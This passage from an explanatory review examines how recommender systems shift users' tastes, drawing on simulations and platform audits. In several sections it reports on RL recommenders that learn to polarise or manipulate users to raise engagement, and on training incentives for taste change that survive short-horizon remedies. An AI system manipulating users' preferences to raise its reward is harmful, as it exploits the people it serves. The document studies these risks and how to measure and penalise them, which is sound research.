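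The scores may also overstate the reduction. If a user's history has no item with a particular warning, the method adds an imaginary one to avoid dividing by zero. A user who had never seen a film with that warning, and who gets no recommendations with it, therefore scores −100 per cent although nothing has changed. Nobody had voted on about 79 per cent of the film–warning pairs, so a recommender that favoured obscure films could look safe because those films lacked labels. These problems affect the comparison with users' histories more than the comparison between popularity and pornography.

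Kovacs and colleagues generated recommendations once and didn't feed users' reactions back into the system. Their results concern where a recommender might start, so a user who starts with a low share of warned content could still end up with a high one.

### How other users' choices place harmful content

Kalimeris and colleagues fix the items' positions in advance, but many real systems learn them from what people choose. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, analysed this for BPR, a training method that pushes items a user has chosen above items they haven't. Leaving aside the items used as negative examples, the average update to an item's features is

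update ∝ number of users who chose the item × average vector of those users

A popular item has a large and varied audience, so its features move strongly toward the average user. The features of an item with a small audience move less, and toward whatever those users have in common.

Whether a video acts as a bridge to harmful content therefore depends on who watches it. Suppose street-fight fans have an average vector of (0.1, 0.9), other users average (0.6, 0.1), and each video's features match the average vector of its audience. If half of a boxing video's audience are street-fight fans, its features are (0.35, 0.5), and their dot product with the street fight's features, (0.1, 0.9), is 0.485. If none are, the result is 0.15. The same reaction to the boxing video therefore raises the street fight's score about three times as much when the audiences overlap. Without that overlap, liking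 boxing is weak evidence that a user would enjoy a street fight.

An item's position also affects whether it can rank first. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) prove in *Recommendations and User Agency* that a recommender that always shows the top-scoring item can only recommend items at the outer corners of the feature space. If a nature film lies at −1, a boxing video at 0.5 and a street fight at 1, users with a positive taste all get the fight and those with a negative taste get the nature film. Boxing never ranks first, so a very steep recommender would go straight to the fight without using boxing as a bridge. The harmful items in the work of Kalimeris and colleagues are at such a corner.

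In a real system, rare content may be unable to reach a user's recommendations. In matrix factorisation models trained on MovieLens, Dean and colleagues found that the films they couldn't show to be reachable had fewer ratings and lower average ratings. With 16 features, their test confirmed only about 60 per cent of films as reachable for a user with a history of under 100 films. With 256 or more features, it confirmed about 99 per cent. A model with few features can thus keep rare content, harmful or not, out of recommendations, while one with more features can recommend it to the few users who want it.

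Harmful content that appeals only to a small group is mainly a risk to users whose histories already resemble that group's. When many people choose such content, it moves toward the average user's tastes, so it can reach people with no particular interest in it. *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025) summarises earlier research that found recommenders based on popularity or social networks particularly likely to recommend misleading content.

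## Does optimising for long-term engagement give the system a reason to change tastes?

In most of the models so far, the recommender changes users' tastes but doesn't choose items for that effect. The Optimal Oracle of Jiang and colleagues is an exception, because it selects items by how strongly they change the user. A recommender with less knowledge can end up doing something similar if engineers train it to maximise engagement over weeks instead of engagement with the next item, because changing the user then becomes one way to raise the total.

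Suppose a system makes two recommendations and counts the likes. The user likes content A 60 per cent of the time, however often they see it. They like content B only 40 per cent of the time the first time they see it, but 90 per cent of the time after that.

| Plan | Expected likes, first step | Expected likes, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
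| B, then A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B, then B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system with a short horizon, which counts only the next like, picks A, while a system that counts both likes picks B. Many systems multiply future rewards by a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1. Such a system picks B if 0.4 + 0.9*d* is more than 0.6 + 0.6*d*, which is true when *d* is above two thirds.

The total is the same whether B is a chess lesson that makes later chess videos more enjoyable or a street fight. Tastes can also change under a short horizon. If A were the item that became more appealing with exposure, the short-horizon system would keep showing A and the user's tastes would still change. The horizon determines whether the objective rewards that change.

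Engineers often use reinforcement learning (RL) to optimise for long-term engagement. An RL system tries actions and learns a rule for choosing them, called a policy, that earns as much total reward as possible. But RL with *d* = 0 would still pick A. An ordinary prediction model could also pick B without RL, if engineers trained it to predict likes over both steps using data from users who had seen the same content twice.

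### Polarising users in order to please them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a system changing a user's opinions as a means to more engagement. They consider it learnable whenever recommendations can change a user's opinions in ways that can raise later rewards. To tell whether a system exploits this, they compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on tastes. They count the system as exploiting user tampering if the two policies ever recommend different things, so drift in tastes that makes no difference to the policy doesn't count.

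In the simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles 40 per cent of the time and on the others 10 per cent of the time. Each article from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

The researchers used Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The recommender learned a policy with roughly three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent the first quarter of the session mostly testing reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on, before returning to left-wing ones in the second half. For right-wing users, the pattern was the same with left and right swapped.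 Centrist users, whose tastes the recommender couldn't shift in this model, were shown what they already liked.

Showing right-wing articles first can increase the total number of clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong left user. If 8 right-wing articles were enough to raise the user to the limit, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Even if it took 16 right-wing articles, the total would still be more than 12.

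A crude comparison policy that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the best-performing source earned rewards similar to Q-learning's. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that Q-learning converged on an unsafe policy even though a safer one was available. But if users' tastes didn't change, the crude policy would get at most about 10 clicks from the strong left user, fewer than showing left-wing articles throughout. Its random phase probably polarised users too. If so, the two policies had a similar effect on users, though only Q-learning had selected for it.

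The result also depends on opposing content pushing people away, and Araújo notes that the evidence for this is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows only that an RL recommender can exploit user tampering, and that it provides less evidence about real platforms.

### A short horizon may not hide the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training the system only on immediate reactions, an obvious remedy, can fail. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if training would tend to find the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Training on immediate rewards is meant to keep the incentive hidden, meaning present but not revealed.

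Their test is a game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's score by a full point. Cooperating is therefore like content B, because it gives up something now for a better position later. A system that optimises only for the current round should defect, and the researchers count defecting as a pass.

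Systems that learned by ordinary methods almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, but those that had happened to cooperate were in a better position, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, the systems often failed.

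Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The system tended to repeat its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds gave higher rewards. It could then wrongly attribute the benefit of the earlier move to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article on a topic increased users' interest in that topic, and users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't. With population-based training, which selected for accurate predictions of clicks, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The recommender was not penalised for losing users, since it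 was scored on the accuracy of its predictions for those who remained.

Companies also select among recommenders by testing versions on different groups of users and keeping the one with the best results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with experts from seven platforms and several universities, reports that tests that decide whether to launch a feature usually last one or two weeks, while teams' goals often rest on comparisons over six to twelve months. If a version makes its users easier to satisfy, its test results improve as long as the same users stay with it. Krueger and colleagues didn't study such tests, and choosing among a few versions is a much weaker form of selection than population-based training. Still, a company could favour recommenders that change tastes even if each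 learned only from the next click.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the systems among copies of the environment, so that when one system gave up reward, another benefited. This mostly worked in the game, but not in the news simulation.

### Measuring the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose to estimate how a new policy would change people's tastes before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. The network estimates a user's current tastes from their history, and a fixed formula turns those tastes into a probability for each possible choice. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices likely. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the network estimates a user's tastes, the policy offers some items, and the formula simulates a choice. The simulated choice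 is added to the history, and the process repeats.

The researchers then compare the value of the chosen items under the user's new tastes with their value under tastes they consider safe. If the user ends up valuing ten street fights at 0.9 each but would have valued them at 0.2 each under the safe tastes, the difference is 7. The researchers use two reference points, the user's initial tastes and the "natural" tastes that would have developed under a random recommender.

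The simulated users' tastes lay on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At 80 and 270 degrees, users chose less randomly, which let a recommender earn more engagement. Users also adjusted their tastes toward what they expected the recommender to offer. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items, measured by three standards. The penalised policies were trained to maximise the sum of all three.

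| Policy | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon (RL) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy without the penalty earned the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that users would, on balance, have slightly disliked if their tastes had developed naturally. The short-horizon policy shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon policy kept tastes much closer to both reference points.

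Engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below the level that the ordinary short-horizon policy achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a platform might not accept it. The penalised policies were also trained to maximise the measures on which they did well, so those results are unsurprising.

These figures come from policies trained and scored with full access to the simulated users. The learned model of users was less reliable, though it still ranked the policies correctly. For the unpenalised long-horizon policy, it estimated a value of 2.05 under natural tastes, when the true value was −1.09. An engineer who relied on that estimate would have underestimated the shift. The researchers say they chose a setting in which RL would produce a policy that shifts tastes, so the experiment can't show how common such settings are in practice.

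A penalty for departing from initial tastes discourages the chess lesson as much as the street fight, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes static. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two caps instead, one on the total shift relative to a baseline policy and one on the shift in any single step. Unlike a penalty, a cap rules out a large shift however much extra engagement it would bring, but somebody still has to choose the baseline.

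### When a longer horizon favours correction

Optimising over a longer period can also make a system less likely to recommend harmful content, if that content drives people away. Suppose users like a harmful video 60 per cent of the time, but each one has a 10 per cent chance of making them leave for good. They like a harmless video 50 per cent of the time and stay. Over four videos, the harmful kind gets slightly more likes on average, 2.06 compared with 2. Over five, the harmless kind gets more, and over thirty it gets 15 likes compared with 5.7.

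Two platform tests reported by Cunningham and colleagues show this kind of reversal. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual adjustments for quality. After a month, the group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years its activity was lower. YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than a comparison group's after three months. In a 2021 post about its recommendations, YouTube mentions only the eventual gain, which it puts at 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. A company that decided after two or three weeks could have rejected both corrections.

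These tests are the best evidence for the benefits of optimising for long-term engagement, but they mostly concern content that people soon regret. In Facebook's test, the largest effects came from the adjustments against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising. A person who has come to enjoy violent videos may stay and watch more of them. If harmful videos drive away one user in a hundred but make five in a hundred open the app twice as often, the number of visits rises by 4 per cent. An objective based on visits would then favour the harmful videos.

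People also disagree about whether harmful content attracts more engagement in the short run. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. In its post, YouTube reports no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get relatively few views. But YouTube had been demoting borderline videos since 2019, which would itself reduce their views.

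### Asking users what they think

Surveys could reveal regret that doesn't show up in clicks. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model then predicts the answers of viewers who weren't asked. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Several platforms had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention (whether people keep coming back), but in 2024 the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this.

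Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on viewers' ratings of how well videos matched their interests. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure.

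Asking viewers how well a video matches their interests can separate what they clicked on impulse from what interests them. It is less useful for detecting changes in taste, because a viewer whose interests have moved toward street fights could truthfully answer that a street fight matches them very well. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of true satisfaction, but answers depend on the wording, and satisfied users can still be watching harmful content. YouTube acknowledges this second problem, noting that somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

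Surveys don't remove the incentive to change tastes either. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system trained on human feedback can improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. If the two-step example used five-star ratings instead of likes, a long-horizon system would still pick B.

### What production systems do

In 2025 and 2026, several large platforms were testing or using longer horizons, though their length varied greatly. *RecoMind* (2025) compared an RL policy that maximised rewards within a single session with a policy that picked the best next item, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With the RL policy, users watched 8.85 per cent more videos, and watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent.

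Longer-term gains were much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou ran for a fifth of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, which the paper describes as highly significant at that scale.

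Pinterest has tried to improve retention by optimising for earlier behaviour that predicts it. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether people will return to items they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by about 1 to 1.4 per cent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) identifies behaviour within a session that predicts retention and uses it as a reward. The paper explains that retention itself is hard to optimise because return visits are infrequent, come late and are only partly due to any one recommendation. Pinterest has deployed this method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

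That difficulty may offer some protection. When the signal is so weak, a system may not learn that changing someone's tastes over several months would bring them back more often, so the incentive could exist without the system acting on it. The protection is weaker within a session, where feedback is plentiful and RL has produced much larger gains.

A recommender trained with RL doesn't necessarily optimise for long-term engagement. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) used RL to raise the scores that a separate model gave to recommendations, and found gains of up to 0.43 per cent in its production measures. This kind of training doesn't require estimating how a recommendation will change the user.

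Outsiders can see some of what platforms predict. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* includes a prediction of how long a user will spend watching short videos after clicking on one in the home feed, so the ranking takes into account more than the first video. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, warns that the models and their inputs change frequently. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls on platforms to publish the weights they give to different predictions and the measures they use for long-term value and for judging their product teams. Without this information, outsiders can't easily tell how strongly a platform rewards future engagement.

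Even full disclosure of a system's objective wouldn't show whether it had learned to change users' tastes. To find out, a platform would have to randomly assign users to versions optimised for long-term or short-term engagement and compare how their tastes developed.

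## Does the system correct itself when a user turns away from harmful content?

If a viewer who has watched street fights for weeks decides to stop, how soon the feed changes depends partly on how strongly the learning rule responds to a dislike. We can see this with the rule from the first worked example, using a single video whose only feature is 1, a learning rate η of 1, and a user vector *u* that starts at zero.

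The first like raises *u* by 0.5 and the second by 0.38. The increases keep shrinking because the system assigns each like a higher probability than the one before. After 21 likes, *u* reaches 3 and the predicted chance of a like is 95 per cent. Four dislikes in a row would then undo those 21 likes, lowering *u* to 2.05, 1.17, 0.40 and finally −0.19.

At *u* = 3, a dislike is a much bigger prediction error than a like, so it moves *u* about 20 times as far. The estimate therefore falls quickly once a user starts to dislike the video.

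The same asymmetry helps content come back. If a long run of dislikes has lowered *u* to −3, four likes raise it above zero, so a person who gives in and watches a few fights could see them return about as fast as they disappeared.

A lower learning rate slows both amplification and correction. With η = 0.1, it takes about 220 likes to reach 3 and 40 dislikes to get back below zero. Engineers who lower η to limit amplification therefore also make a user who turns away from the content see ten times as many unwanted videos.

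### What keeps a rejection from reaching the system

The calculation assumes that the system records every rejection as a dislike, but often it doesn't. A viewer may linger on a fight without wanting to, and regret it. Suppose the system counts lingering as a like, and a user who wants no more fights still lingers on six in ten. The score then settles at about 0.4, where the predicted chance of a like is 60 per cent, and never turns negative.

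Some systems, such as the recommender simulated by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, don't record when a user declines a recommendation, so they can't learn from it. If only likes change *u*, then *u* stays at 3 even when a user skips every fight.

Recording the skips may not be enough either if the user skips everything. Suppose fights and nature films have one feature each, fights score 3, nature films score 0, and β is 1, so fights make up 95 per cent of the feed. After the user has skipped four of each, fights still make up 77 per cent, because both scores have fallen and softmax depends on the difference between them. If the user skips four fights but likes four nature films, the share of fights drops to 17 per cent, which means much of the correction comes from the user finding something else to like.

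To correct itself, the system has to offer the user something else. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a recommender that sees only part of a table of users and items, fills in the rest, and keeps only the strongest patterns. Suppose 90 users like five popular items and 10 other users like five niche ones. The strength of each pattern, its singular value, is the square root of the number of likes in it, which is about 21 for the popular items and 7 for the niche ones. If limited exploration removes every pattern weaker than 10, the system predicts that nobody is interested in the niche items, and it offers the popular items even to the 10 users who want the niche ones. A user who turns from street-fight videos to videos about an obscure hobby could be in the same position.

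Fedorova and colleagues note that some people respond by engaging with a niche topic more often than they would like to in the moment, to keep the system recommending it. In the model, a group of mainstream users can help them by deliberately giving a niche item high ratings that don't reflect their own tastes, which can make the item's pattern strong enough to survive.

The asymmetry between likes and dislikes also doesn't help users whose own tastes have shifted toward fights, because these users don't reject that content.

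### Discounting old reactions

The learner with a fixed η keeps no record of individual reactions, so new ones gradually overwrite old ones. In other designs, old reactions affect the estimate for much longer. Standard Thompson sampling counts every like and dislike equally, however old. After 1,000 likes in a row, it would take 1,000 dislikes to bring the estimated like rate down to 50 per cent. A learning rate that falls over time has a similar effect, since later reactions move the estimate less.

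Algorithms for "non-stationary" problems, in which the right answer changes over time, often discount old data. Suppose every stored reaction loses 1 per cent of its weight whenever a new one arrives. After *n* dislikes, the old likes make up 0.99^*n* of the total weight, which falls below one half at *n* = 69. Without discounting, this took 1,000 dislikes. Khritankov and Pilkevich suggest that discounted Thompson sampling may suit users who suddenly lose an interest, though they didn't test it.

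Discounting limits how precise the estimate can become. If each reaction loses 1 per cent of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the estimate is never more precise than one from about 200 equally weighted reactions, however long the user stays. Discounting also weakens the evidence from past rejections. If the system discounts all its records at every step, including those for items it isn't showing, then after 300 other videos, 20 refusals of street fights weigh about as much as one new refusal. The system might then show a fight again. Showing rejected content again is useful for someone who has only lost interest in cooking videos for a while, but may be unwelcome to someone trying to stay away from gambling.

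### Changing what one watches on YouTube

It is hard to measure how long old tastes keep shaping recommendations by studying ordinary users on a real platform, because nobody knows what the same person would have seen if their viewing hadn't changed. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem with automated accounts that replayed real people's viewing histories. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen tracked from October 2021 to December 2022.

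To test persistence, the researchers picked 44 histories heavy in far-right videos. One bot watched 30 videos from such a history and another watched 120. Both then switched to the history of a person who watched mostly moderate content, while a control bot continued with the far-right history. The bots ran in early 2023, and at every step the researchers recorded what YouTube recommended on its homepage and in the sidebar beside the current video. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

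Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar looked the same as a moderate viewer's, and far-right videos had on average disappeared from it after 30 to 40. The length of the earlier far-right history made no difference to the sidebar. The homepage was less partisan to begin with but changed more slowly. Its average leaning became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained at the end of the 90 steps. Old recommendations also lasted longer on the homepage when the far-right history was longer.

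The sidebar result is probably weaker evidence than the homepage result of what the system has learned. Sidebar recommendations are matched to the video being watched, so part of the change could come from the moderate video on the screen and would vanish if the bot opened a far-right video again. The homepage isn't tied to a particular video, so it depends more on the system's estimate of the user.

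Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested what happens when a partisan viewer stops choosing videos and follows recommendations instead. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the others followed the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation or a random homepage recommendation. Across 125 histories, the viewing of the bots that followed recommendations was generally less partisan than what the person had chosen. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. For homepage recommendations, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.002 points on the partisanship scale. Forty such videos would add 0.08 points, or one standard deviation of the scores.

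The same held after "bursts", in which a person watches several far-right videos close together. Earlier work had found that a burst predicts more far-right viewing later. This appears to be because the person's interest has grown, since the recommendations shown to the bots after a burst were still more moderate than what the person went on to watch.

YouTube's 2023 recommender moved heavy far-right viewers toward the political center when they let it choose what to watch. But the comparison starts from existing viewing histories, which earlier recommendations may have helped shape. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers can't rule out that a slower run would have produced different results.

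### Watching the rebuttals

In an earlier test, *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), bots watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it, playing up to 30 minutes of each video. The test covered five topics, with ten runs per topic, in March 2021, and people labelled the recommendations. The table gives the share of recommendations of each kind at three points.

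| Topic and kind of video | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11, promoting | 14% | 43% | 13% |
| Vaccines, promoting | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| Vaccines, debunking | 12% | 9% | 37% |
| Flat earth, debunking | 19% | 16% | 48% |
| Chemtrails, debunking | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Only the 9/11 and vaccine recommendations got significantly worse in the first phase. In the second, recommendations improved significantly on every topic except the moon landing. The 9/11 recommendations returned to roughly where they had started, and the vaccine recommendations ended up better than at the start. Search results showed no bubble to begin with.

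The recommendations came from the sidebar, where the problem of context is more serious. The first two columns show what appeared next to promoting videos, and the last shows what appeared next to debunking ones. The rise from 14 to 43 per cent is therefore a fair measure of what the system had learned, since the same kind of video was on the screen both times, but the fall back to 13 per cent combines the effects of learning and context. A longer version of the study, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), found a sudden improvement right after the first debunking video. Context would explain that more easily than the system revising its estimate of a user who had just watched 40 promoting videos.

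Both YouTube teams used a more drastic remedy between runs, deleting the account's watch history. Tomlein and colleagues checked this by watching five videos on each of a few topics, deleting the history and comparing the homepage, recommendations and search results. They found no trace of the earlier viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also saw no previously watched topics on their accounts after a reset. These were modest checks, but they suggest that YouTube users could get a fresh start this way, though they would also lose the recommendations they liked.

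### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

On YouTube, the bots could leave the old content by opening something else. TikTok's For You page plays one video after another, so a user mostly reacts to what arrives. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested which reactions steer the feed away from the old content. They ran accounts in TikTok's mobile app and cloned them by replaying one account's recorded network traffic from another. The clones started with the same viewing history, and their feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

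The accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, watching only those on the topic. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5 per cent of the feed, and fitness reached 38 per cent. Accounts that skipped everything saw 8.5 per cent cooking, 1.5 per cent sports betting and 1.5 per cent fitness.

In a first test with cooking, clones of a personalised account scrolled through another 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed when the account kept watching them, 16 per cent when it skipped them, and 4.75 per cent when it marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history. Using the button about ten times reduced cooking videos more than skipping 32 of them.

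This comparison is somewhat unfair to skipping because the skipping accounts skipped every video, which gave TikTok no evidence that they disliked cooking more than anything else. The other accounts used "Not Interested" only on cooking videos. As in the example with fights and nature films, skipping might have worked better for a user who watched videos on other topics.

However, the test may understate the button's effect. The accounts watched each cooking video before pressing the button, which sent TikTok one signal in favour of cooking and one against. The feed still moved away from cooking, so the button seems to have outweighed the watching. But users first have to find the button by opening the share menu or pressing and holding the video.

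The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of the three topics. The amount of unwanted content fell with both skipping and "Not Interested." It fell more with "Not Interested" in ten of the fifteen runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again while their twins went on rejecting it. Among accounts that had rejected videos by skipping them, the topic came back significantly more strongly for those that resumed watching than for their twins in all five cooking runs, four of the fitness runs and two of the betting runs. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, and it was less common among accounts that had used "Not Interested".

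Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports that negative feedback works only temporarily unless the user keeps repeating it. But in the experiment, the accounts whose feeds returned to the topic had not only stopped giving negative feedback but also watched every video on the topic that TikTok showed them, and a responsive recommender should react to that. The experiment didn't compare these accounts with new ones discovering the topic for the first time, so it can't show whether the earlier rejection had any lasting effect. For a person trying to give up betting, though, how quickly the content returns may matter more than whether the system is at fault.

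These figures don't allow a direct ranking of the platforms. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that their bots in the persistence test watched just under four minutes per video, so the 30 videos that neutralised the sidebar amount to nearly two hours. In the TikTok experiment, a skip lasted at most two seconds, so 200 would take less than seven minutes. TikTok's feed may therefore need more rejections but less time. The YouTube bots also gave the system plenty of evidence of a new taste, while the skipping accounts on TikTok gave none.

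### How many skips undo a watch

Bots behave more consistently than people. The Washington Post's *Spending hours on TikTok?* (2025) drew on the watch histories of 1,100 TikTok users, covering about 15 million videos over six months of 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) published a Post analysis of nearly 900 American users that estimated how many skips it takes to cancel one full view.

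For each video on a topic, the analysts counted how many of the user's previous 50 videos and next 50 videos were on that topic. They averaged the difference separately for videos the user watched almost to the end and videos the user skipped. If a watch came with 1.1 more videos on the topic and a skip with 0.5 fewer, it would take 2.2 skips to undo a watch. The figure was 2.2 for mental health and 1.3 for both cats and politics.

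In both cases a skip counts for less than a watch, whereas in the opening example a dislike counted 20 times as much as a like. These results are compatible because the relative weight of likes and dislikes in the learning rule depends on the predicted chance of a like. When that chance is below one half, a like counts more than a dislike: 1.3 times as much at 43 per cent and 2.2 times as much at 31 per cent. A topic that people watch only now and then would therefore look harder to get rid of, even if the platform treated it like any other. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the newspaper on a parallel project, similarly suggested that mental health may be a topic users want only sometimes.

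The results could have other explanations. The users chose when to watch and when to skip, so after watching a video in full they may also have searched for the topic or liked other videos about it. Any change in the averages after a full view would then include the effect of those searches and likes. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it doesn't reflect how its recommendations work.

Amy Russell told the newspaper that TikTok videos had led her to an ADHD diagnosis that changed her life for the better. Later she wanted fewer of them, but about one video in eleven on her feed was still about mental health, and scrolling past didn't seem to help. Another user, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, had to stop using the app for a while because videos about her symptoms made them worse. She said "Not Interested" no longer seemed to work. TikTok has added a menu that lets users choose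 to see more or less of 12 topics, but mental health isn't one of them.

### When the platform makes the correction

A platform can also decide to show less harmful content without any signal from the user. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website in September 2025 and January 2026, most of them for 15 days after a day of searching for an assigned topic. When a recommended video matched an account's interests, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Even so, personalisation was much weaker for flat-earth, vaccine and climate videos than for cooking, and the feeds moved strongly toward neutral content on some of these topics. By contrast, personalisation was strong for US politics, and those feeds gradually drifted toward left-leaning videos, whereas several earlier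 studies had found a push toward right-leaning ones.

Such policies make correction harder to measure. If vaccine videos become rarer in every feed, a user who has just turned away from them will also see fewer, whether or not the system responded to that user's behaviour. YouTube says that its changes in 2019 cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent, so its recommender may already have been limiting such videos when both groups of bots ran. Tomlein and colleagues had expected to find less misinformation than a similar audit from mid-2019, but they found no overall improvement. Recommendations were better on the moon landing and worse on vaccines.

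A control account that keeps watching the old content can show whether recommendations changed because of what the other accounts watched or for another reason. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used one, and its sidebar stayed almost as partisan as before, so the change in the other bots' sidebars was a response to what they watched. Tomlein's bots all switched to debunking videos, so there was no such comparison. Kaplan and colleagues used control accounts in the first cooking test, but not in the second phase of the fifteen runs that followed.

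## Is it enough to put a penalty on harm in the objective?

A platform could estimate how much harmful content users consume and subtract a penalty for it from the objective that the recommender maximises, instead of waiting for users to reject that content. Chee and colleagues analysed a penalty of this kind, and one of their theorems implies that it can affect recommendations only if the system also accounts for how its recommendations change users' tastes.

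### Harm that comes from outside the recommendations

In this model, harm comes only from the "organic" choices that users make after rejecting the platform's harmless suggestions. The platform offers *k* items at a time. If *W* is the sum of their weights, e^*s*, the user accepts one of them with probability

*W* / (*W* + *c*)

where the constant *c* represents the appeal of looking elsewhere. With *c* = 3, the value in the paper's experiment, a single film with a score of 1 has a 48 per cent chance of acceptance.

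Whatever the user consumes, recommended or not, pulls their tastes toward it, while the anchor pulls them back toward their inherent tastes, *u*₀. If the item has features *v*, then

new *u* = (1 − *a* − κ) × old *u* + *a* × *v* + κ × *u*₀

Here *u* stands for the user's real tastes, which the platform is assumed to know. The pull *a* can differ between harmful and harmless items. (The paper writes α for the pull and β for the anchor weight κ.)

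The platform wants a high acceptance rate, *A*, and few harmful choices, so it maximises

*A* − λ × (chance of a harmful choice)

where λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that a fraction *h* of the user's organic choices are harmful. The chance of a harmful choice is then (1 − *A*) × *h*, and the objective becomes

(1 + λ*h*) × *A* − λ*h*

If tastes are fixed, the platform can't influence *h*, so the objective is highest when *A* is highest, whatever the value of λ. The platform should therefore offer the *k* items with the highest scores, as an ordinary recommender would (the paper's Theorem 1).

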